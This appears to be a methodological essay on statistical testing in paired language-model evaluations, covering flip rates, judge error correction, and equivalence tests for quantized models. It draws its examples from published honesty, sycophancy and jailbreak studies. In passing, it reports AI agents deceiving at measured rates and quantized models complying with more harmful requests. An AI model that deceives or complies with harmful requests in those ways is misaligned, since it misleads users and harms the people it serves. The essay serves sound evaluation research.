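Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tested steering on MASK in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. They published honesty rates, but not confidence intervals or how many examples flipped in each direction. Llama 3.1 8B went from 20.8% to 38.0% honest. If they used the 1,000 public examples, the margin of error is at most 4.6 points for any combination of flips that fits those rates, so the 17.2-point gain is clearly more than sampling noise. They tuned the method on a quarter of MASK and reported results on all of it. If tuning inflated the gain on that quarter by 10 points, the overall gain would be 2.5 points too high.

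A smaller change in the same study is harder to interpret. An older form of steering, applied at a single layer, lowered the honest rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 27.0% to 24.4%, which Góral and colleagues describe as steering that backfires. On 1,000 examples, the fall is significant only if fewer than about 175 items changed outcome between the two runs. If the runs were unrelated, about 380 would have changed. The true number is lower than that, but readers cannot tell whether it is below 175.

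Two scores can differ significantly even when their separate error bars overlap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports MASK scores of 81.2% and 77.1% for two steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B, each with its own interval. With 1,000 examples, those intervals would overlap, running from about 78.8% to 83.6% and from 74.5% to 79.7%. But the mid-p value for the paired difference would be at most about 0.045, even if the two methods gave different results on as many examples as their scores allow.

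Comparing p-values between interventions can also mislead. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one kind of honesty training reduced an agent's deception rate from 51% to 40%, a statistically significant change. Another kind also reduced the rate, but the interval for the change included zero. This difference in significance is not evidence that the first kind works better. Testing that would require a direct paired comparison of the two trained models. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does better by matching responses by item and applying the exact McNemar test to the responses that changed.

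### What 221, 662 and 11,435 items can resolve

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, tested a method for choosing among candidate answers against six other selection rules on five models. The model rates each candidate's helpfulness and risk, and the method picks the most helpful one within a risk budget. The test sets included 221 items from HHH, where the model must choose the most helpful, honest and harmless option, and a filtered set of 662 TruthfulQA questions. The largest was SafetyBench, with 11,435 multiple-choice items.

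They describe their statistics as including a power analysis but do not print minimum detectable changes. Connor's formula supplies them:

| Items | 20% flip rate | 30% flip rate | 40% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 221 (HHH) | 8.4 points | 10.3 points | 11.9 points |
| 662 (TruthfulQA) | 4.9 points | 6.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 11,435 (SafetyBench) | 1.2 points | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses a shortcut that gives practically the same values here, 2.80 × √(flip rate/N).

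Observed flip rates on HHH ranged from 26% to 65%, so the test could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 15 points. Only four of the 30 HHH comparisons were significant, two in favor of the new method and two against it. On SafetyBench, 27 of 30 comparisons were significant, 25 of them in favor of the new method. The next table gives four of the HHH comparisons with Bonett-Price intervals, where *b* counts the items that only the new method got right and *c* counts those that only the other rule got right.

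| Model | Other rule picks the answer that the model | *b* | *c* | p | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | judges most correct | 51 | 35 | 0.105 | −1.0 to 15.4 points |
| Llama 2 13B | judges most correct | 23 | 38 | 0.072 | −13.6 to 0.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | is most likely to write | 31 | 56 | 0.010 | −19.4 to −3.1 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | is most likely to write | 100 | 43 | below 0.0001 | 15.5 to 35.6 points |

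Nguyen and Tran-Thanh sensibly don't claim superiority on the two smaller sets, but they do conclude that the method improves safety there without degrading helpfulness. 221 items can hardly support that conclusion. The second row is compatible with a loss of 13 points, and the third shows a significant loss. They used McNemar's test with a continuity correction, but omitting the correction would not change which HHH comparisons are significant.

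The paper gives accuracies and a verbal summary for TruthfulQA but no flip counts. The method's largest lead over the best other rule was 4.8 points, or about 32 of 662 questions, which would be significant under the paper's test only if fewer than about 250 questions flipped. The scoring is also crude because it compares the wording of an answer with lists of true and false reference answers, so a true answer in unusual words can fail.

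The flip counts match the published accuracies on SafetyBench but are off by a few items on HHH. In the first row of the table, for example, the published accuracies differ by 18 items, while the flip counts differ by 16. This discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions, but it suggests that the two tables come from slightly different runs or scoring rules.

### The same questions in another format

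*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 article on the forum LessWrong, describes 62,808 test results from six leading models. Its author wanted to know whether scaffolding, the software that breaks a task into several model calls, makes models less safe. Answer format turned out to matter more. In a follow-up with five models, the author gave the same items as multiple-choice and as open questions:

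| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| Factual recall (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

More lenient scoring of open answers would probably have raised scores on the two control tests as well. A developer who used multiple choice before an intervention and open questions after it could report a truthfulness gain of nearly 6 points even if the model had not changed. That gain would be larger than any TruthfulQA lead in *Safety Game*.

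The format can also change unintentionally. The map-reduce scaffold, which splits each question among several calls and combines their answers, lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.5 points. The author traced the calls and found that 96% to 100% of them had lost the answer options. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 89% of the drop. This drop is the opposite of the usual format effect, presumably because the final call still had to pick an option that the earlier calls had not received.

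Prompt wording also affected scores. Asking models to look for misconceptions improved their TruthfulQA scores, but asking them to look for bias made BBQ scores worse, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. An instruction to reconsider can lead a model to correct wrong answers or abandon right ones, so the net change depends on how many of each it starts with. A test of an honesty prompt therefore needs a matched control prompt that asks the model to reconsider without mentioning honesty.

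Two scoring errors were also nearly published. A fault in the program that extracted multiple-choice answers produced a 48-point gap on one test, and the scores looked normal until someone read the raw responses. Scoring refusals by keyword would have created or reversed five findings.

### How judge errors enter a paired test

Suppose an intervention doesn't change the honesty of a model's answers to any of 100 items, and a judge labels each answer honest or dishonest with an independent 5% chance of error. An item appears to flip if the judge errs on exactly one of its two answers. The probability of this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so on average 9.5 of the 100 items will appear to flip. Like flips from run-to-run variation, these false flips make real changes harder to detect but do not raise McNemar's false-alarm rate.

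Under the formula for judging errors in jailbreak tests, a 5% error rate turns a true honesty rate of *h* into an average measured rate of 0.05 + 0.9*h*, so any true change shrinks by a tenth. A real change of 10 points with a flip rate of 20% becomes a measured change of 9 points with a flip rate of nearly 26%, which raises the number of items needed for 80% power from 155 to 247. An error rate of 5% is optimistic, because when Ren and colleagues labeled 150 MASK examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result on 86.4%. If the remaining 13.6% were independent errors on a yes-or-no score, about 24 of 100 unchanged items would appear to flip, and a true change would shrink by 27%.

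Judge errors that differ between conditions do more damage, as they did for jailbreak success rates. Suppose steering makes a model write in a more careful, hedged style, and the judge now mistakes 15% of dishonest answers for honest ones instead of 5%. If the true honest rate stays at 50%, the measured rate still rises from 50% to 55%. Adding items makes this false gain more likely to be significant, from about a quarter of tests with 100 items to 99% of tests with 1,000.

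A second judge helps only if it does not share the first judge's bias. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that switching between two judges reversed none of their leads, which suggests that the leads did not come from errors peculiar to one judge. However, both judges were language models and might react to style in the same way.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct the result for it. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,100 questions, each answered before and after an honesty intervention.

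1. The judge labels both answers to every question. Each question gets a change of +1 (became honest), −1 (became dishonest) or 0.
2. The developer picks 100 questions at random. People label both answers to each without knowing which came from which model.
3. On the 1,000 other questions, the judge finds 200 improved and 100 worsened, an average change of +10 points.
4. On the 100 labeled questions, the developer subtracts the judge's change from the human one. The difference is −1 on 11 questions, +1 on five and 0 on 84, so the judge overstates the gain by 6 points on average.
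5. The corrected estimate is 10 − 6 = +4 points.
6. The variance is the sum of two parts. The judge's changes contribute 0.29/1,000, and the differences between human and judge contribute 0.156/100. The standard error is 4.3 points.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. A developer who subtracted the 6 points but kept the judge's narrow interval would ignore that uncertainty.

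Later versions of the method give the judge a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well it predicts the human labels. In this example, suppose people rated 14 of the labeled questions as improved and 10 as worsened, and the judge rated 20 as improved and 10 as worsened. The best weight is then 0.58.

| Analysis | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 questions | 10 points | 6.7 to 13.3 points |
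| People alone, 100 questions | 4 points | −5.6 to 13.6 points |
| Corrected, full weight | 4 points | −4.4 to 12.4 points |
| Corrected, best weight | 4 points | −3.1 to 11.1 points |

With the best weight on the judge's scores, the 100 human labels give about as much precision as 183 human labels would alone. The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human and judge scores. In a paired comparison, ρ² is calculated from the change in each item's scores, and here it is 0.5. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each label counts as about one and a half, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

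### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often report that their judge agrees well with people and then run ordinary tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges of varying bias and accuracy and found that the results differ by type of score.

For yes-or-no scores, better agreement lowers the risk of a false alarm but doesn't eliminate it. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, and researchers conventionally call values above 0.8 "almost perfect." At a kappa of 0.81, strongly biased judges still produced false alarms in about 37% of tests. For graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a slight preference for one condition can produce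 a statistically significant result.

In a real example with unpaired data, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics. Their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. A test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from trained raters for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Correction with 30 human labels per topic raised the p-value for the models' scores to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of essays to label, and 5.0% of them gave a significant result.

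The correction can also recover an effect that is missing from the judge's scores. In a simulated test of 60 items, scores from a judge biased toward long answers showed no benefit from a plainer writing style. With 15 labeled items per condition, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true gain of 1.5.

Arawjo requires at least 15 human labels per condition and recommends at least 30. He also requires at least 50 items scored by the judge. In a paired test, people must label the same items under every condition. His software does not correct McNemar's test, so it uses a corrected paired t-test for yes-or-no scores.

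Such small label sets may contain none of a judge's errors when those errors are rare. A judge that errs on 5% of answers has a 21% chance of matching all the human labels in a set of 30, and the method would then treat it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labeled items per condition, one false positive and one false negative, to keep the interval from becoming too narrow.

The method fails if the labeled items are not a random sample, for example because the developer labeled the ones that looked suspicious. It also fails if the developer used the same items to improve the judge's prompt, since the judge will then make fewer errors on them than on other items. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. For MASK, people have to label both the model's belief and its statement, because a mistake about either can cause an honest answer to be scored as a lie.

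## Model updates that are meant to change nothing

Developers often change a model in ways that users should not notice, such as moving it to new hardware, switching to faster software, or compressing it by storing its numbers with less precision (quantization). Unlike in the earlier examples, the developer here hopes to find no change in behavior. A test that is too small will nearly always find none, even when the behavior has changed.

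Kübler and colleagues compared altered models with their originals on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Although these benchmarks measure capability, the same design works for safety evaluations because it needs only a yes-or-no score for each item under both versions, such as whether the model refused. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, *b* is the number of questions that only the original got right, and *c* is the number that only the altered version got right.

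| Change | *b* | *c* | Flip rate | Net loss | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same model run again) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| One processor instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Different processors | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and memory of earlier text (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
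| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | practically zero |

The last two versions lost accuracy. FP8 flipped almost as many answers as KV-FP8, but its flips split evenly.

### Flips under lossless changes

The first three changes should be lossless because the model and its instructions stay the same. Switching to different serving software should also be lossless, but it produced the highest flip rate of the four, 2.8%. Kübler and colleagues used temperature 0, so the flips come from rounding errors. These depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, which varies with the hardware, software and other requests in the same batch.

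The flip rate for a plain rerun averaged 1.3% but varied widely between benchmarks. The 5,000 mathematics problems had 328 of the 331 flips, a rate of 6.6%, and the other five benchmarks had three in total. Long written solutions probably give a rounding difference more chances to change a word, which then changes the rest of the answer. Safety tests usually score written answers too, so developers should measure their own rerun rate instead of relying on the 1.3%.

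Even restarting a server can change a model's decisions. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that choose one option from a fixed list, using the same 2,400 questions each time. Restarting one serving program left the output identical, while restarting another changed 0 to 22 decisions, depending on the model and its number format. Quantizing to 8 bits changed 21 to 51 decisions, and quantizing to 4 bits changed 84 to 139.

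### Flip rate or net change

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed the flip rate as a warning sign. Their compressed models mostly stayed within 2 percentage points of the original's accuracy, but flipped up to 13.6% of answers. They found that about as many answers turned from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though a changed wrong answer can land on another wrong option. This is because models have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. When they compressed Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 13.2% of its wrong answers on one benchmark changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones.

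Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade open-ended conversations. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 and six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23, which suggests that flips accompany a real decline. But all six comparisons use the same baseline score, from only 80 two-turn questions, so if the original scored high by chance, every compressed version would look worse. Three compressed versions of the 13B model scored higher than their original, by as much as 0.35, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain part of the 70B model's decline. They describe flips only as a warning that may not lead to visible harm.

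Kübler and colleagues object that harmless changes also cause flips. They tested a rule that treats a flip rate of 5% or more as a sign of degradation, using the threshold from Dutta and colleagues' paper. The rule flags FP8, which lost nothing, and misses an 8-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B that flipped only 4.2% of answers but lost 0.61 points (p = 0.00001).

The same contrast appears in safety data. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave three small models 562 harmful requests, along with the first eight tokens (word fragments) of a compliant reply. A judge labeled whether each model continued into harmful content. A positive net change means more harmful replies than the original model gave.

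| Model | 8-bit flip rate | 8-bit net change | 4-bit flip rate | 4-bit net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5 and Llama flipped about equally often, but only Qwen2.5 became more harmful, with 68 flips toward harm and 33 away from it.

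There is still a good case for the flip rate when any change in safety behavior matters. The net change gives every item the same weight, so a newly answered question about nerve agents cancels a newly refused request for song lyrics. A developer may also have blocked the old model's known failures with filters that would not catch the new ones. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) lists other systems that need exact agreement with the original, such as stored answers and regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. In one of Blagojevich and Sunderland's full comparisons, the compressed model's score on 31,275 questions fell by a net six, because 436 decisions got worse and 430 got better.

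The case for the net change is that it measures the overall rate of harmful answers and has a natural null hypothesis, an even split. Kübler and colleagues argue that no principled null hypothesis exists for the flip rate. Blagojevich and Sunderland offer one by subtracting the flip rate of a restart from that of the compressed model on the same questions. For the 8-bit version of their smaller model, the excess was 2.1 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.7, contrary to their prediction that this version would stay within restart noise.

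The answer then depends on which harmless change serves as the baseline. When Kaya reran two of the original models on 100 prompts each, every reply was identical. Against a baseline of zero changed replies, even the 8-bit copies would fail, although none showed a significant net change. Kaya therefore uses the 8-bit copy as the baseline for the 4-bit one.

A developer needs the net change to judge whether the model gives harmful answers more often, and the flip rate, compared with that of a harmless change, to judge whether earlier findings about particular prompts still hold. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) provides a third kind of evidence by tracking individual prompts that go from refusal to compliance, which is useful for finding severe failures. A report of this count should also include the number of prompts that go from compliance to refusal, because an unchanged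 model would produce some of both.

### One-sided tests

The p-values in Kübler and colleagues' table are one-sided. They give the probability that *b* or more of the flips would be losses if each flip were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Gains, however many, never count as evidence of a change. When losses outnumber gains, the one-sided exact p-value is half the two-sided one.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can decide a borderline case. Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.29 points with KV-FP8, as 453 answers changed from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right. The p-value is 0.025 in a one-sided test and 0.0502 in a two-sided test. Kübler and colleagues call the loss significant, but a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

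Their choice meets the conditions for a one-sided test because they fixed the direction beforehand and the update would go ahead whether behavior improved or stayed the same. Picking the direction after seeing the results would double the risk of a false alarm.

In safety testing, whether a change in refusals is harmful depends on the prompts tested. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Kaya found that the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0%. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. A one-sided test for lost refusals would give a p-value close to 1, and the developer would report no problem. But the copy's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak (p = 0.017, in an analysis that Kaya had not planned). A one-sided test suits a list of harmful requests if the developer also tests a list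 of harmless requests for a rise in refusals.

### Combining many comparisons

An update check usually covers several test sets. If nothing has changed, six independent tests at the 0.05 level still have up to a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The next table shows this problem with another of Kübler and colleagues' versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one that stores only the weights in 8 bits. The p-values are calculated from their published flip counts.

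| Benchmark | *b* | *c* | One-sided p | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 10 | 3 | 0.046 | 0.23 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 303 | 270 | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 | 26 | 0.34 | 1 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 79 | 83 | 0.65 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 138 | 163 | 0.93 | 1 |

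Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, here six, the next smallest by five, and so on. Results count as significant, in that order, until one of these products reaches 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. Only the loss on GPQA remains significant here.

Kübler and colleagues wanted a single verdict for all six benchmarks and propose three ways to get one.

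The pooled test treats the benchmarks as one long list and adds up the flips in each direction. The totals are 577 and 549, which give a p-value of 0.21. The gain of 25 questions on MMLU-Pro canceled much of the loss on the other benchmarks.

The largest-drop test uses the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss. Here that is GPQA, where losses exceed an even split by 2.8 standard errors. Each of many simulations randomly labels every flip on all six benchmarks as a loss or a gain, with equal probability, and records the most extreme benchmark. In 1.4% of the simulations, that benchmark was at least as extreme as GPQA was in the real data, so the p-value is 0.014.

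Fisher's method combines the six p-values by adding up their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2, which gives 25.3. If nothing had changed and the tasks were independent, this number would follow a chi-squared distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, two per task, and would be at least that large 1.3% of the time. Fisher's method can show that at least one benchmark got worse, but not which one. It also needs separate items for each test, so it would be wrong to use it when the same prompts are scored once for refusal and once for harmfulness, though Holm's correction would still work.

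The tests rank in the opposite order for KV-FP8, whose losses were spread over the three largest benchmarks. The pooled p-value is 0.00002, compared with 0.0004 for Fisher's method and 0.0009 for the largest-drop test. In simulations, Kübler and colleagues also found that pooling is best at detecting an even decline, the largest-drop test is best when the decline is in one task, and Fisher's method is in between. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. In theory, that rule could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, but the rate in their simulations was lower.

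The rule flags the version with 8-bit weights, but the evidence against that version is weak. Kübler and colleagues tested ten versions of this model, including the lossless ones. Applying Holm's correction to the ten Fisher p-values raises the p-value for the version with 8-bit weights from 0.013 to 0.11, while the results for KV-FP8 and the 4-bit version remain significant.

Pooling alone is risky in safety evaluations because it can hide a serious loss in one category. When Kaya pooled the three models, there were 138 flips toward harmful replies and 112 away from them (p = 0.11), which hid the clear shift in Qwen2.5. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found a more extreme case with a map-reduce scaffold, which splits each question among several calls. On a sycophancy test, the scaffold raised sycophancy by 16.8 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered it by 18.8 in Llama 4,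 so the two changes average close to zero. A developer could use the pooled test for the overall rate and test each category separately with Holm's correction.

### When "not significant" proves nothing

Suppose a developer compresses a model and tests both versions on the same 100 harmful requests. The compressed model answers four requests that the original refused and refuses four that the original answered. Eight responses changed, but the refusal rate is the same and McNemar's p-value is 1, so the developer could easily report that compression preserved safety.

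The data do not support that. The standard error is √8/100, or 2.8 points, so a 90% interval (±1.645 standard errors) runs from −4.7 to +4.7 points. Compression could have lowered the refusal rate by 4 points, and this test would often fail to detect it. Even the loss that Kübler and colleagues detected in KV-FP8 would not be detectable on a list of ordinary size. With 500 questions and the same rates, about 25 flips would go one way and 21 the other, giving a one-sided p-value of about 0.33.

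Unlike a significance test, which assumes no change, an equivalence test assumes that the change is at least as large as a chosen margin. It concludes that the change is smaller only if the data provide enough evidence against that assumption. The audit of SycEval used an equivalence test to rule out a formatting effect of 4.5 points or more.

The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One test checks whether a fall as large as the margin can be rejected, and the other does the same for a rise, each at the 0.05 level. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the true change cannot be beyond both ends of the margin at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

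With four flips each way, the interval of ±4.7 points fits within a 5-point margin but not a 3-point one. The pass at 5 points is fragile, because the Bonett-Price interval is ±5.1 points and exceeds both margins.

If none of 100 items flips, the simple formula is useless because its interval has zero width. The Bonett-Price interval is ±2.3 points, which is still a little narrow, because a model that had lost 2.5 points of refusals would show no flips 8% of the time. A developer who needs a firm guarantee can use the exact upper bound for zero failures, which is 3.0%. Blagojevich and Sunderland report an exact bound wherever a restart changed nothing. For example, no flips in 2,400 decisions means a true flip rate of at most 0.15%, at a slightly stricter confidence level.

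### Non-inferiority

A developer may not mind if a model refuses *more* harmful requests after an update. A non-inferiority test checks only that any fall in the refusal rate is smaller than the margin, so only the lower end of the 90% interval matters. The next table applies a 3-point margin to invented results, with Bonett-Price intervals for the change in the refusal rate.

| Items | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Two-sided p | 90% interval | Equivalent? | Non-inferior? |
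|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.3 to 2.3 points | yes | yes |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −5.1 to 5.1 | not shown | not shown |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.9 to 10.9 | not shown | yes |
| 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 0.01 | −1.6 to −0.4 | yes | yes |

In the last row, the loss is both statistically significant and smaller than the margin. This can happen because a large test can establish that a change is real and small. Gringras reports this result for two kinds of scaffolding. Each lowered pooled safety scores by a significant 0.8 points but stayed within the 2-point margin he had registered in advance. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by at most 4.8 points, but still met a margin of 10 points.

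An equivalence result also depends on the accuracy of the labels. In Kaya's test with prewritten openings, the judge's labels put the 4-bit copy of Llama within ±3.0 points of the original, inside the planned 5-point margin. An estimate from human labels on a sample of the replies had an interval from −9.1 to 10.7 points, too wide to show equivalence within that margin.

### Items needed to show that little changed

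If the update really has no net effect, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs

N = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *f* / *m*²

items, where *f* is the flip rate and *m* the margin, both as proportions. An equivalence test needs more, because the estimate can miss on either side. The 0.84 becomes 1.28, which leaves a 10% chance of failure at each end.

| Flip rate | Non-inferiority, 5 points | Equivalence, 5 points | Non-inferiority, 3 points | Equivalence, 3 points |
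|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 124 | 172 | 344 | 476 |
| 10% | 248 | 343 | 687 | 952 |
| 20% | 495 | 686 | 1,374 | 1,904 |

With a true flip rate of 8% and no net effect, the developer's test of 100 requests would show equivalence within 5 points less than one time in five, even with the simple interval. If the update does cause a small loss, more requests are needed, because the test must then distinguish that loss from the margin.

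Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, publishes similar tables for capability benchmarks, based on flip rates in 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. For a 2-point margin on the knowledge test MMLU, where the typical flip rate is 14%, Singh calculates a required sample of 2,164 items. That calculation uses a normal quantile of 0.84, which gives an equivalence test only 60% power. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,000 items.

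Most of the evaluations in Singh's collection are too small to show whether a compressed model scores differently from its original. Among 309 comparisons from one vendor, 17% showed equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% showed neither. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model and its original had exactly the same score, but 128 of those comparisons had flips.

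### Who should set the margin

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible," and six cited a figure computed from the results.

Researchers who choose a margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough for the test to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, labels its test with a 7-point margin exploratory because a reviewer suggested the margin after the main results were known. Another honest option is to report the narrowest margin that the data would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" because they rule out larger effects but don't establish that effects within the bound are too small to matter.

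*PRISM* also widened its intervals from 90% to 98% because it tested five equivalence claims at once. A developer needs that correction if they would announce whichever categories pass, but not if they release the update only when every category passes, since a single failure then blocks the release.

Medicine has more experience with choosing a margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) advises drug companies on using these designs to show that a drug works. A draft guideline from the EMA, the European medicines regulator, also covers showing that a treatment's risks are no worse. *The Non-Inferiority Margin*, a teaching text, describes the margin as a clinical and ethical judgment that the regulator has to accept before the trial begins.

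The same division of roles would suit safety evaluations. The team that wants to ship an update benefits from a wide margin, so someone who answers for the harm should set it. That could be a separate safety team, the customer who deploys the model, or a regulator. Statisticians can then work out how many test items the margin requires. One margin will rarely fit every category. A 3-point drop in refusals may be tolerable for requests to reproduce song lyrics, but if a model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, the same drop quadruples its failures, from 1% to 4%.

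*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* notes that its bounds do not limit small effects that accumulate over repeated rounds. Ten updates that each lose just under 3 points could all pass a test with a 3-point margin and together remove almost 30 points of refusals. Comparing each new version with a fixed original, instead of the previous version, prevents this.

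## How often published differences exceed the noise

No one appears to have counted how many published results on sycophancy, jailbreaks or honesty are small enough to be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety, but did not combine their results because their tests, attackers and judges differed too much. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of what researchers report and from reanalyses of a few leaderboards, and most of it concerns capabilities.

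### What researchers report

In the largest survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced new benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the 16.0% figure mainly describes tests of capability. The other 84% may still have reported real differences, particularly where the difference was large and the benchmark had many items. Error bars would be hard to interpret for many of these benchmarks, because only 17.1% chose any of their items at random.

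For safety, the samples are much smaller. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. No result included the information needed to judge how strongly the trials were related. Readers can't calculate an exact interval for the harm rate in the other results, let alone run a paired test.

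In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for five research practices. Nine papers discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, but a limitations section was enough to count. None cited an independent check of its main claim, though with ten papers the 95% interval for that share reaches 27.8%. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not record whether they used statistical tests.

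### Leaderboard gaps

Kotawala counted unresolved differences between five open models on four tests from a capability leaderboard, covering science, common sense, language and mathematics. Of the 40 pairwise comparisons, 11 were "unresolved", meaning they had a resolution ratio below 1. These were all seven differences of 2 points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger differences were resolved.

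That standard is stricter than the usual one for significance, so some unresolved differences are still significant. Kotawala also compared adjacently ranked models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, and found four of the nine pairs unresolved. Of those four, the difference between the eighth and ninth models was significant, with an exact p-value of 0.008. The other three were not significant.

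The number of unresolved pairs rose to six of nine when Kotawala treated the test's 14 subjects as groups of related questions. This correction had the largest effect on the comparison between the fourth and fifth models, which were 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap would take 433 questions without the correction and 13,621 with it. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, this gives a design effect of 31.5.

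That correction is appropriate for a claim about how the models would compare on new subjects, but a claim about these 14 subjects does not need it. The result also depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in two left five of the nine pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. Grouping by difficulty is questionable because Kotawala measured difficulty by how well the same ten models did.

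### Gains scored by a language model

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, comes closest to comparing published gains with the noise, again mostly for general quality and not safety. Nine language models judged the answers of 42 systems, and Anand used their scores to estimate how large a difference between two systems must be to exceed the noise. Anand then collected improvements claimed in other papers.

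All 17 gains on MT-Bench, a conversation test, were below its threshold of 0.54 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with a median of 0.17 points. Another 53 gains were differences in win rate, the share of cases in which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's. Of these, 37 were below the threshold for one judge and 27 were below the threshold for two judges.

These counts depend on what counts as noise. Anand treats the judges as a sample from a larger population, so the thresholds allow for disagreement between judges about which system is better. Adding questions does not reduce the noise from this disagreement. A claim only that a system scores higher according to one named judge can exclude that noise, so its threshold would be lower. The panel also included a deliberately weak judge, and the scoring instructions were not MT-Bench's own. When Anand used the original instructions,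 the threshold for 30 questions fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, so the instructions probably matter less than the choice of judges.

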